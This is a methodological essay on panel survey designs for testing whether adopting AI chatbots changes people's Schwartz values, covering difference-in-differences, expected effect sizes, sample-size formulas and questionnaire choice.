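# Panel designs for measuring value change before and after people adopt AI

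## What the design tries to find out

To measure value change, researchers can use a panel, which is a survey repeated with the same people in several rounds, called waves. They ask people about their values before and after some of them start using artificial intelligence (AI), then compare the change among those who started with the change among those who did not. The method of measuring values comes from social psychologists. Most of the statistical methods come from economists, who developed them for questions such as whether job training raises earnings. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used the whole design to study basic values and AI use, though all its parts are in use elsewhere.

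About a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults report using AI every day, according to surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who talked with a chatbot over repeated sessions. If these people hold different values from people who do not use AI, the question is whether AI changed their values or people who already held those values took up AI.

At least one survey has found such a difference. *AI and values* (Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff, 2024) reports on 1,025 German internet users surveyed in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched. Those who used ChatGPT gave more weight to excitement, pleasure and power, while those who did not gave more weight to conformity. *AI and values* assumes that the values came first and shaped the use. That is plausible so soon after the launch, but the assumption becomes less safe with every further year of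 use.

### Values, attitudes and opinions about AI

A value here is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that a person uses as a guide across situations. The definition comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory most researchers in the field use. Schwartz stresses in *Basic Human Values* that people rank their values. Almost everybody thinks success and kindness are both good, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. A value priority is how important one value is to a person relative to their other values.

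Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and groups them into four higher-order values:

| Higher-order value | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement, novelty, challenge) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others), tradition |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status, control over people and resources) |
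| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to one), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism (pleasure for oneself), combines elements of both openness and self-enhancement. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) counts it under openness because answers to the hedonism questions correlate more closely with answers about that group.

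The ten values form a circle that runs from self-direction through universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, then back to self-direction. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person who seeks novelty will have trouble preserving old customs. So if a behaviour correlates positively with one value, Schwartz expects it to correlate positively with the neighbouring values too, more weakly with each step round the circle, and negatively with the values on the far side. The German result roughly fits this pattern, since stimulation and hedonism are neighbours, power is close to them, and conformity is across from them. But achievement is between hedonism and power, and Kero and colleagues list no difference in achievement between users and non-users.

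An attitude is narrower than a value because it concerns a particular object or situation. The opinion that AI is useful, or that it threatens jobs, is an attitude, and a month with a chatbot may well reverse it without changing the person's values. The German survey shows why researchers should distinguish the two. People who approved of AI differed from people who rejected it on tradition and self-direction, but ChatGPT users and non-users did not differ on either value. Similarly, *An Analysis of Students' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* links an open attitude to ChatGPT with valuing autonomy, professional recognition and challenge, which describes who likes ChatGPT but is not evidence that ChatGPT changed anyone's values.

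In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), Schwartz discusses a well-known four-item measure of "materialist" values, which asks people to choose among goals for their country. When researchers replaced the item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs, the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. Which version produced more materialists depended on whether people were more worried about inflation or unemployment at the time. A panel on AI that relied on questions about AI would have the same weakness, because the news about AI changes monthly.

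There is some experimental evidence that using AI can briefly shift people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed AI-written considerations. The conversations moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns, mainly self-enhancement, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points relative to the control group. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI. Because participants were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot or not, the choice to use AI cannot explain the result. However, the experiment tested only short conversations. Researchers can hardly assign people to use or avoid AI for several years, so to study effects over that period they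 have to work with people who chose for themselves.

### Why the obvious comparisons fail

Schwartz reports that people who value stimulation, hedonism and self-direction are more ready to adopt innovations (his example is using the internet), and that people who value conformity, tradition and security are less ready. If this is right, a single survey would show the German pattern, or something close to it, even if ChatGPT had no effect on values.

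AI users and non-users can differ in their values even if values don't influence the decision to adopt. In the Italian survey data of *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), women's odds of using an AI chatbot were about 0.4 times men's. The odds for people aged 65 and over were between a ninth and a seventh of those for people aged 18 to 24, depending on the statistical model. Older people also tend to put more weight on security, tradition and conformity, and less on stimulation and hedonism. Chatbot users will therefore differ in values from the rest of the population simply because they are younger. Researchers should adjust for age and sex, but these adjustments can't show whether the value or the use came first.

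Psychologists face the same problem in other parts of life, and distinguish self-selection (people choose settings that suit their values) from socialization (people acquire the values that suit the setting). In classic research, the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler found that people in jobs with more autonomy value self-direction more. Schwartz takes this to mean that such jobs raise the importance of self-direction. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, are more cautious because the studies they refer to did not follow people over time, so the workers may just as well have picked jobs to match their values.

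Bardi and colleagues followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already fitted their new life early on, which points to self-selection. Socialization was more evident when the transition changed more of a person's life, so it was clearest among the migrants. Someone who starts using a chatbot keeps the same home, language and friends, so if AI use works like these transitions, self-selection should account for much of the difference between users and non-users. I would not rely too heavily on this analogy, however. The researchers also took their first measurement shortly after the transition began, when people could already have adapted somewhat, and the same problem matters for studies of AI use.

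A study that follows AI users over time also needs a comparison group, because people's values change anyway. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. On average, achievement became less important to them, while power, conservation and self-transcendence became more important. If they had started using chatbots halfway through, a researcher without a comparison group could easily have attributed all of these changes to the chatbots. Schwartz attributes value change not only to ageing but also to life stages, such as raising children, and historical events, such as wars and depressions.

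A before-and-after comparison is even weaker when people report their earlier values from memory. Balceraite, Vindaca and Usca (2026), in *Pedagogical Interaction and Social Values in Lifelong Learning*, asked 160 people in Latvia to rate their values as they were now and as they had been before AI tools became common. The ratings hardly differed, and the researchers concluded that core values had stayed stable. They acknowledge that the method captures how stable people feel they have been and does not measure change objectively. People whose priorities have shifted may well remember their old priorities as similar to their new ones. Even perfect recall would show only the total change over those years, without separating the effect of AI from other influences.

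### The score nobody can observe

Researchers want to know how adopting AI changes a person's values. An adopter is someone who has passed a stated threshold of AI use by a given wave of the panel. Suppose an adopter has a score for self-enhancement at the second wave. She would have had some score on the same day if she had not adopted, and statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes. The difference between them is the effect of adoption on her, which nobody can ever observe because she cannot both adopt and not adopt.

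For a whole group the aim is more modest. The average effect on adopters is the mean difference between adopters' values and what those values would have been without adoption:

$$\text{Average effect on adopters} = E\big[\,Y_{i2}(1) - Y_{i2}(0) \;\big|\; D_i = 1\,\big]$$

Here $Y_{i2}(1)$ is person $i$'s score at wave 2 with adoption, $Y_{i2}(0)$ is their score at that wave without it, $D_i = 1$ marks the adopters, and $E$ is the average. For each adopter, the panel records $Y_{i2}(1)$ but not $Y_{i2}(0)$.

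Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024) note in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, a survey of the statistical methods, that most recent work estimates this kind of average, the effect on those who actually received the treatment. People who have stayed away from AI might respond quite differently, and the effect of 2023's chatbots on the people who adopted them may not carry over to later systems or later users. The average can also be zero when AI shifts the values of half the adopters one way and half the other.

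Difference-in-differences is a way of standing in for the missing score. It takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change among a comparison group over the same period:

$$\text{Difference-in-differences} = (\bar{Y}_{A2} - \bar{Y}_{A1}) - (\bar{Y}_{N2} - \bar{Y}_{N1})$$

The bars denote group averages, $A$ and $N$ denote adopters and non-adopters, and 1 and 2 denote the waves before and after adoption. With only two waves, everyone who has not adopted by the second counts as a non-adopter. With more waves, researchers can distinguish not-yet-adopters, who adopt later in the study, from never-adopters, who do not adopt during it.

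An invented example shows how much the comparisons can differ. Researchers measure self-enhancement on a scale from 1 to 6. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 0.8. Nobody uses AI at the first wave, and some people have adopted it by the second.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 3.60 | 3.56 | −0.04 |
| Non-adopters | 3.20 | 3.18 | −0.02 |
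| Adopters minus non-adopters | +0.40 | +0.38 | −0.02 |

A researcher who ran only the second wave would find AI users 0.38 higher on self-enhancement, nearly half a standard deviation, and might conclude that AI makes people more self-seeking. Following only the adopters would show a fall of 0.04, which might suggest that AI makes people less self-seeking. But non-adopters also fell, by 0.02, so the difference-in-differences is −0.04 − (−0.02) = −0.02, a fortieth of a standard deviation. The gap between the groups already existed at wave 1, before anybody in the study had used AI.

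Whether −0.02 is the effect of adoption depends on the score adopters would have had without AI. If their score would have fallen by 0.02, as non-adopters' did, they would have ended at 3.58, and AI accounts for the further drop to 3.56. But adopters differ from non-adopters, perhaps in age, and their values might have changed differently even without AI. If they would have ended at 3.50, the effect of adoption is +0.06. The first reading assumes parallel trends, meaning that without adoption, adopters' values would on average have changed as much as the comparison group's. These four averages can't confirm that assumption.

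### Whether a change is for the better

Even if researchers established that AI use makes people care less about conformity, the finding would not show whether that change is good. Schwartz's circle shows which values conflict but doesn't rank them from better to worse. Readers who accept all the study's results could still disagree about whether people had freed themselves from their neighbours' opinions or become less considerate of their neighbours.

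Asking whether the new values suit people's circumstances doesn't help much either, because people can adapt to bad conditions. Bardi and colleagues cite studies that link a fit between values and circumstances with well-being, but they also cite evidence that citizens of formerly communist countries held values that fitted life under communism.

A panel could instead ask people whether they endorse the change in themselves, but the answers would be hard to interpret because people judge such changes partly by their current values. Someone who has come to care more about success will tend to judge the change by standards that now favour success, though the same person might have deplored it a few years earlier. Researchers can record both judgments, but which one should count is an ethical question that a larger sample or an earlier baseline would not help answer.

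## How large a change to expect, and how many people are needed to detect it

Before choosing a panel, researchers have to decide how small an effect of AI they want to detect. A study of a few hundred people will probably miss a small shift, even one that affects millions, but detecting the smallest shifts will take more people than most panels have. Evidence on how much adults' values change anyway, and how much experiments have changed them, can help researchers decide.

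### How much adults' values change without AI

Two teams have used the LISS panel, a Dutch internet panel of households drawn at random from the population register. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 people through seven waves between 2008 and 2020. Values changed most among the youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992. For women in this group without higher education, the importance of stimulation fell by 0.046 points a year and that of security rose by 0.030 points. Each rating was scored relative to the person's own average. After adjustment for generation, age, sex and education, the standard deviation of people's starting levels was about 0.78 for stimulation and 0.46 for security, so these women's scores on both values changed by about 0.06 standard deviations a year.

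That is probably near the upper limit for adults. Only 106 of the 1,599 people were this young, and the standard deviations exclude the wave-to-wave fluctuation that widens the spread of scores in other studies. Among people born between 1946 and 1964, stimulation fell by 0.014 points a year and security rose by 0.015. Hedonism, achievement and conformity showed no detectable change in any generation.

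Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, drew a much larger sample from the same panel: 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had answered the value questions at least once between 2008 and 2019. They found slow average changes in four values and no significant change in conformity, benevolence or self-direction. Unlike Leijen and colleagues, they found a decline in achievement, but they counted the item "social recognition" as achievement, whereas Leijen and colleagues used it as their only measure of power.

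Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017. The other was the Socio-Economic Panel, a general population survey, from which they used data on 7,833 West Germans born between 1966 and 1978 who had answered between 1990 and 2016.

| Sample | Values that rose (standard deviations a year) | Values that fell (standard deviations a year) |
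|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 | Universalism 0.021, hedonism 0.008 | Stimulation 0.015, achievement 0.015 |
| West Germans, from an average age of 21 to 45 | Conservation 0.022 to 0.024, self-transcendence 0.012 | Openness to change 0.028, self-enhancement 0.018 to 0.028 |
| German peace activists, from an average age of 28 to 46 | Conservation 0.021, self-transcendence 0.011 | Self-enhancement 0.008 |

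The Dutch figures come directly from the statistical model. We calculated the German ones by dividing the change between the first and last fitted averages by the standard deviation in the first wave and by the number of years. A range shows the different rates for people with and without tertiary education. These conversions are rough, partly because the first-wave averages that Smallenbroek and colleagues list do not always match the points where their fitted curves begin. A yearly rate also does not show whether the pace was uneven. The activists' openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years and then returned to 4.76, so a study with only the first and last waves would have found no change.

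Average value scores hardly change over short periods, even in a crisis. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, surveyed 187 people in July 2020, when infections were low, and again about 100 days later, at the peak of the second wave. He expected conservation to become more important, but none of the four higher-order values changed significantly. The average changes ranged from −0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations of the change scores, and converting them into yearly rates would only magnify the noise.

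Ordinary change in adulthood is therefore around 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations a year for the values that change at all, and faster among people in their twenties. If two years of AI use moved people by 0.10 standard deviations, that would equal almost five years of the Dutch rise in universalism, and a shift of 0.05 would equal more than two. Dutch women score about 0.31 standard deviations higher than Dutch men on benevolence, according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, so 0.05 is about a sixth of that gap. A shift that small would be hard to notice in a friend but worth knowing about across a population. It seems reasonable to design a panel to detect an effect between 0.05 and 0.10.

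A change of this size could also be confused with ordinary differences in ageing. Smallenbroek and Stanciu estimate that stimulation scores fall 0.019 standard deviations a year faster among people who joined the panel at 39 than among those who joined at 59. If adopters were typically 20 years younger than the comparison group, their scores would fall nearly 0.04 standard deviations further over two years even if AI had no effect.

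### Passing fluctuation and lasting change

Individuals' scores move much more than the averages do. In the Dutch data of Smallenbroek and Stanciu, between 41% and 55% of the variation in each value came from the same people answering differently at different times. Steady rises or falls that differed from person to person explained only 1% to 2% of the variation there, and about 3% to 10% in the German panels. A model of steady trends would miss a sudden, lasting change, so these figures don't prove that the remaining movement was temporary.

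The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey offer a better test in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They compare two models. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed level, and their answers scatter around it because of mood, recent events or careless answering. In the active updating model, people change and stay changed until something moves them again. Three waves are enough to compare the models, by predicting the third answer from the first two:

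$$E(Y_{i3}) = a + b_1 Y_{i1} + b_2 Y_{i2}$$

If dispositions are settled, the first and second answers are equally good clues to a person's fixed level, so $b_1$ and $b_2$ should be equal. If people update actively, the second answer already contains everything the person has kept from the first, so $b_1$ should be zero. Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 attitude and behaviour questions from the American General Social Survey. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better. Lasting change did occur, somewhat more often among younger people and on high-profile issues.

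Their questions did not measure basic values, but the Dutch panel shows a similar pattern. In Leijen and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's scores in one wave and the next averaged about 0.53 across nine values, and it was almost the same whether the waves were one year or three years apart. Between 2008 and 2020 it was 0.44. If people had kept every change they made, as in the active updating model, the correlations would multiply from wave to wave, leaving only about 0.02 after six steps. So most of the movement between any two waves must have been temporary fluctuation or measurement error.

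Some of the change lasted, because the twelve-year correlation (0.44) was lower than the one-year correlation (0.53). A rough calculation separates lasting change from fluctuation and error. If fluctuation and error are equally large in every wave, they lower both correlations by the same proportion, so dividing 0.44 by 0.53 cancels them out. The result suggests that the lasting part of people's scores still correlated at about 0.8 after a further eleven years.

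Italian studies with another questionnaire found higher correlations, which again varied little with the time between surveys. Over 100 days of the pandemic, Vecchione found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for the four higher-order values. In the eight-year study of people in their twenties, Vecchione and colleagues found average correlations of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. If people accumulated lasting changes quickly, the correlation over four years should have been much lower than over 100 days. The samples differed in age, so the comparison is approximate.

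Researchers need at least two waves after people adopt AI to distinguish lasting change from passing change. Vecchione describes an Australian study in which openness to change became less important at the start of the pandemic and had returned to its earlier level by late 2020. Anyone who stopped measuring in the spring would have recorded the change but missed its reversal, and a single wave soon after adoption has the same weakness. Researchers should also ask when each person last used AI, because daily users are more likely than others to fill in a questionnaire shortly after a conversation with a chatbot, when a brief shift may not yet have worn off.

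### What experimenters have managed to shift

Psychologists can change people's reported values in the laboratory. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments, most of them with university students. Several found shifts of about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. In one series, participants spent 30 minutes reading about the benefits of caring for others, recalling times they had done so, and writing an essay to persuade others of its importance. Self-transcendence rose by 0.53 standard deviations, and another experiment in the series still found an effect of 0.43 after four weeks.

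These results are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary AI use. The experimenters chose a value and used several methods to push people toward it, which a chatbot doesn't do when it helps somebody write a letter. Few checked whether the effect lasted for weeks. The only experiment in which the exposure lasted for months had four participants, who lived in a sealed space simulation for 180 days. However, Russo and colleagues argue that lasting change is more likely when the cause acts gradually and repeatedly, and people do use chatbots repeatedly.

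In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people discussed a dilemma with one of three chatbots or, in the control group, read a fixed text. The researchers instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or advocate values. They assigned 50 people to each chatbot and 50 to the control group, and estimated the effect as a difference-in-differences.

The conversations moved people towards personal focus, which combines openness to change and self-enhancement, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as much as many of the deliberate manipulations did. But the shift had almost gone by the next task, and half the participants finished the whole session within 29 minutes, so it lasted only minutes. The control group also read AI-written text, so the experiment measured what conversation adds to reading such text. It doesn't show how people who used AI would differ from people who had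 no contact with it.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a longer-lasting effect from a chatbot that did try to persuade. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. After rating each of four acts, participants spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot instructed to change their judgment. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

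The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At 5, it chose a direction at random. Average ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 when it argued for strictness, and were 4.67 after two weeks. They fell from 7.48 to 6.98 when it argued for leniency, and were 6.81 after two weeks. Ratings of the control acts did not change significantly. Only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness, because the others had no first ratings low enough. With both directions combined and two outliers removed, the difference from the control condition after two weeks was only just significant (p = 0.043).

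Another problem is that the first rating determined the direction of persuasion. Extreme answers are partly due to chance, so the next answer tends to be closer to the average even if nobody has tried to change it. This regression to the mean would raise the low ratings and lower the high ones, just as successful persuasion would. Participants' first ratings averaged about 6.1. If two ratings of the same act correlate at 0.7, acts first rated 3.19 would average about 4.05 the next time, and acts first rated 7.48 would average about 7.05. On that assumption, regression would account for more than half of each shift after two weeks. It could also explain why the shifts seemed to grow, since people are better able to remember their first answer, and so may repeat it, after five minutes than after two weeks.

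The stable control ratings are weaker evidence against regression to the mean than they seem. The main comparison did not separate control acts with high first ratings from those with low ones, so regression in the two directions would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The most direct check would be to divide the control acts by the same rule as the discussed acts and subtract their shifts from those of the discussed acts. Even if the effect survived this check, it would be a change in judgments about particular acts, which are closer to attitudes than to values in Schwartz's sense, despite the paper's title.

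Neither experiment shows what months of ordinary use do. Rahman and colleagues studied one conversation on a topic they had chosen because it set personal goals against social ones, and Teng and colleagues studied deliberate persuasion. Ordinary users choose their own topics, many of which have little to do with values. The effects of repeated conversations may also fade or accumulate. If every shift wears off before the next conversation, a year of use produces no lasting change. But if each daily conversation shifted people by 0.4 standard deviations and a thousandth of that remained, the total after a year would be about 0.15 standard deviations, even though no experiment of this kind could detect what remained from a single conversation.

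### How many people a study needs

The number of people depends on how much individual scores change from one wave to the next, because an effect of AI has to stand out against this movement. Suppose scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both waves and a correlation of $r$ between them. The variance of the change is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With $n_A$ adopters and $n_N$ non-adopters, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is

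$$2.8 \times \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)} \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_N}}$$

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Power is the probability that the study finds a significant result if the true effect is the size the formula gives. With $r = 0.7$ and 1,000 people in each group, that size is 2.8 × 0.775 × 0.045, or about 0.10 standard deviations. Halving the detectable effect requires four times as many people, so detecting 0.05 standard deviations takes about 3,800 in each group.

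The correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation between waves | Smallest detectable effect with 1,000 per group | People per group to detect 0.10 | People per group to detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (Dutch panel, twelve years apart) | 0.13 | 1,800 | 7,000 |
| 0.53 (Dutch panel, successive waves) | 0.12 | 1,500 | 5,900 |
| 0.70 (close to the Italian studies) | 0.10 | 940 | 3,800 |
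| 0.77 (Italian young adults, last four years) | 0.085 | 720 | 2,900 |

A researcher who assumed a correlation of 0.7 and then used the Dutch panel would need over 50% more people than planned. When the correlation between the two measurements is below 0.5, the change score is noisier than a single score. Researchers still need the earlier measurement to account for gaps that existed before adoption.

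For the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, with 50 people in each group and a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, close to the shifts they found. Studies near their detection limit tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because a modest effect becomes significant only when chance inflates it. The experiment found no significant difference at the next task, but a remaining shift of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations could have gone undetected. It could rule out a large lasting effect, but a panel study is meant to detect a much smaller one.

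Testing several values requires even more people. With four higher-order values and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 20%. If researchers divide the 5% equally among the four tests, they need about 5,400 people in each group rather than 3,800 to detect an effect of 0.05.

**Unequal groups.** The size of the smaller group limits what a study can detect. In a panel of 2,000 people with a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable effect is 0.10 if half of them adopt AI and 0.16 if only 200 do. Adding any number of non-adopters to those 200 adopters would lower it only to 0.15. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 21,000 people if one person in ten adopts, compared with 7,500 if the groups are equal. The same limit applies when few non-adopters remain, so a panel can lose power as AI spreads.

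**Clustering.** The formula assumes that people's changes are independent of one another, but members of a household or employees of a firm may change together. If whole clusters adopt at once, researchers should multiply the required sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of people in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between the changes of people in the same cluster. When firms introduce AI for 50 employees at a time, even a correlation of 0.02 gives a factor of 1.98. The 3,800 people per group become about 7,500, in 150 firms. If some members of a cluster adopt and others don't, the penalty is smaller, and comparing people within the same cluster can even make the estimate more precise. Repeated answers from one person form a cluster too, so 1,000 people questioned four times do not count as 4,000 people.

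**Extra waves.** More waves can help because passing fluctuations partly average out. Suppose researchers compare each person's average over $m$ waves after adoption with their average over $k$ waves before it. If dispositions are settled, so that any two waves have the same correlation $r$, the variance of the change is

$$\sigma^2(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Using two waves before adoption and two after, instead of one of each, halves the variance and therefore the required sample. The Dutch panel would then need about 2,950 people in each group to detect 0.05, rather than 5,900. One wave before and three after would reduce the sample by only a third, so a second wave before adoption helps more than a third wave after it.

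If people update actively, averaging waves loses its advantage. Suppose neighbouring waves correlate at 0.7, waves two steps apart at 0.49, and waves three steps apart at 0.34. Averaging two waves on each side then increases the variance of the change from 0.60 to 0.69 (in units of $\sigma^2$), because the outer waves add changes from outside the period around adoption. The Dutch correlations fall so little with time that extra waves should help in practice. But averaging also hides how an effect grows or fades after adoption, and researchers who want to track this have to estimate each wave separately, with less precision.

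These numbers include only people who answer both before and after adoption. Leijen and colleagues analysed only people who took part in all seven waves, which left 1,599 (24%) of the 6,700 who had answered the value questions in 2008. At that rate of loss, a panel that needed 3,800 people in each group at the end would have to start with almost 32,000 in total. A shorter study would lose fewer people, and researchers can keep anyone who misses a wave but has answered both before and after the adoption date.

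## Measuring values so that waves can be compared

Even a large panel is of little use if its questionnaire measures values poorly, or if people interpret the questions differently once they use AI. Researchers often can't choose the questionnaire, because they need baseline data that the panel collected in earlier years with its existing questionnaire. They can still choose how finely to divide the values, how to score the answers and which checks to run.

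### The questionnaires

Many surveys use a version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of other people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Respondents who say they are like a person who wants to be rich get a higher score for power. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) argues that people can recognise their values in such comparisons even if they have never thought about values in the abstract.

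The table compares five questionnaires. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than random error. Most of the reliability figures are Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely people's answers to different items about the same value agree.

| Questionnaire | Length | Reliability | Detail it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
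| PVQ-21 | 21 items, 2 to 5 minutes | Ten values: 0.57 on average. Four higher-order values: 0.52 to 0.77 | Four higher-order values, and ten values with caution |
| PVQ-RR | 57 items, 4 to 8 minutes | 19 values: 0.72 on average. Ten values: 0.77 on average. Four higher-order values: 0.81 to 0.90 | 19, ten or four values |
| HOVS17 | 17 items | Correlation over one year: 0.65 to 0.69 | Four higher-order values |
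| Rokeach items in the LISS panel | 20 of 36 items | 0.18 to 0.62 | Eight of the ten values |
| Revised Human Values Scale | 20 items | No figures yet when its developers described it in 2025 | 19 or ten values, mostly with one or two items each |

The European Social Survey used the **PVQ-21** for over twenty years under the name Human Values Scale. Its reliability is low partly by design. According to the German research institute GESIS, each value has only two items (universalism has three), which the developers chose to cover different sides of the value. One item for tradition is about modesty and the other is about religious or family customs. Many people care about one and not the other, so alpha for tradition is only 0.40 across 29 countries.

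It is also doubtful whether 21 items can separate ten values. Schwartz reports that in 79% of 71 samples, the items for each of the ten values formed a separate region on a statistical map of their correlations. Factor analysis, which tests whether each group of items reflects a single underlying value, gives a less favourable result. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers who used it could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring ones. In the GESIS analysis, achievement and power correlate at 0.98, so a panel could hardly show that AI use had changed one and not the other. The four higher-order values are a safer choice. Their reliabilities in the table come from Vecchione's Italian study.

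The **PVQ-RR** measures the 19 narrower values into which Schwartz later divided his original ten. For example, it separates independence of thought from independence of action. Each item is a single sentence, so it takes only about twice as long as the PVQ-21. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which used a Polish translation, reports the reliabilities for the four higher-order values. Some of the 19 values are still hard to measure with three items each. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, alpha for humility was below 0.50 in most age groups.

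**HOVS17** is a short questionnaire that measures the four higher-order values in Schwartz's theory directly, without measuring the ten values separately. This gives enough detail for a first study of AI use. A German panel has used the questionnaire every year since 2013, and Lechner, Beierlein and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory*.

Members of the Dutch LISS panel rate words or phrases, such as "polite" or "an exciting life", from an older questionnaire by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) matched these items to Schwartz's values. They found none suitable for power or tradition, and only one each for hedonism and security. Self-direction is measured only by "creative" and "wisdom", with an alpha of 0.18, and leaves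 out freedom and independence. The panel is therefore poorly suited to testing whether chatbots make people care less about thinking for themselves. The recoding also involves some judgment, since Leijen and colleagues had earlier derived nine values from the same items. Researchers should choose a recoding before they look at adopters' results.

*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to the PVQ-21. Almost every item is now a single sentence, with the same wording for men and women. Of the 19 narrower values, only achievement has two items. When a value has a single item, researchers can still estimate average change, but they can't check whether that item has started to work differently, because there is no second item on the same value to compare it with.

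### Centring scores on a person's own average

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. To measure priorities, researchers usually subtract a person's average rating in a wave from each of their ratings in that wave. This is called centring, or ipsatizing. Suppose a questionnaire has three items, and someone's rating for success rises from 3 to 6 while her other ratings stay the same:

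| | Wave 1 rating | Wave 1 centred | Wave 2 rating | Wave 2 centred | Change in centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5 | +1 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Security | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Success | 3 | −1 | 6 | +1 | +2 |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The respondent's centred scores for independence and security have fallen, although she rated both the same as before. This makes sense if the scores are read as priorities, because she now rates success above both. But a reader who saw only the centred scores might think she had come to care less about independence. If she had raised all three ratings by one point, none of the centred scores would have changed.

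Centred scores always add up to zero, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. With ten equally long value scales, a rise of 0.10 points in one raw score becomes a rise of 0.09 after centring, and each of the other nine values falls by 0.01. With four higher-order values, the rise becomes 0.075 and the other three fall by 0.025 each. The tenth result follows from the other nine, so ten values do not provide ten independent tests. A study that reports a rise in self-enhancement and a fall in conservation may be reporting the same change twice.

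Researchers can avoid this problem by studying differences between opposing values, such as openness to change minus conservation, and self-enhancement minus self-transcendence. Each person's average cancels out of these differences, so centring does not change the result. This leaves two main outcomes instead of four or ten, but researchers still need the separate scores to see which of the opposing values changed.

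The circle of values offers a further check. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues followed people in four studies and found that when one value became more important to someone, neighbouring values tended to rise slightly and opposing values tended to fall. Centring alone would lower all the other values equally. If stimulation rose among adopters while its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, fell as much as the opposing values, I would suspect a problem with the stimulation items before concluding that AI had changed people's values.

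Researchers also have to decide which average to subtract. In the LISS recoding, benevolence has five of the 20 items, so it would make up a quarter of a simple average of all the items. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues first average the items within each value and then average the eight values, which reduces benevolence's share to an eighth. With either average, researchers must use the same items in every wave. Otherwise, adding an item that people rate highly would lower their centred scores on the rest.

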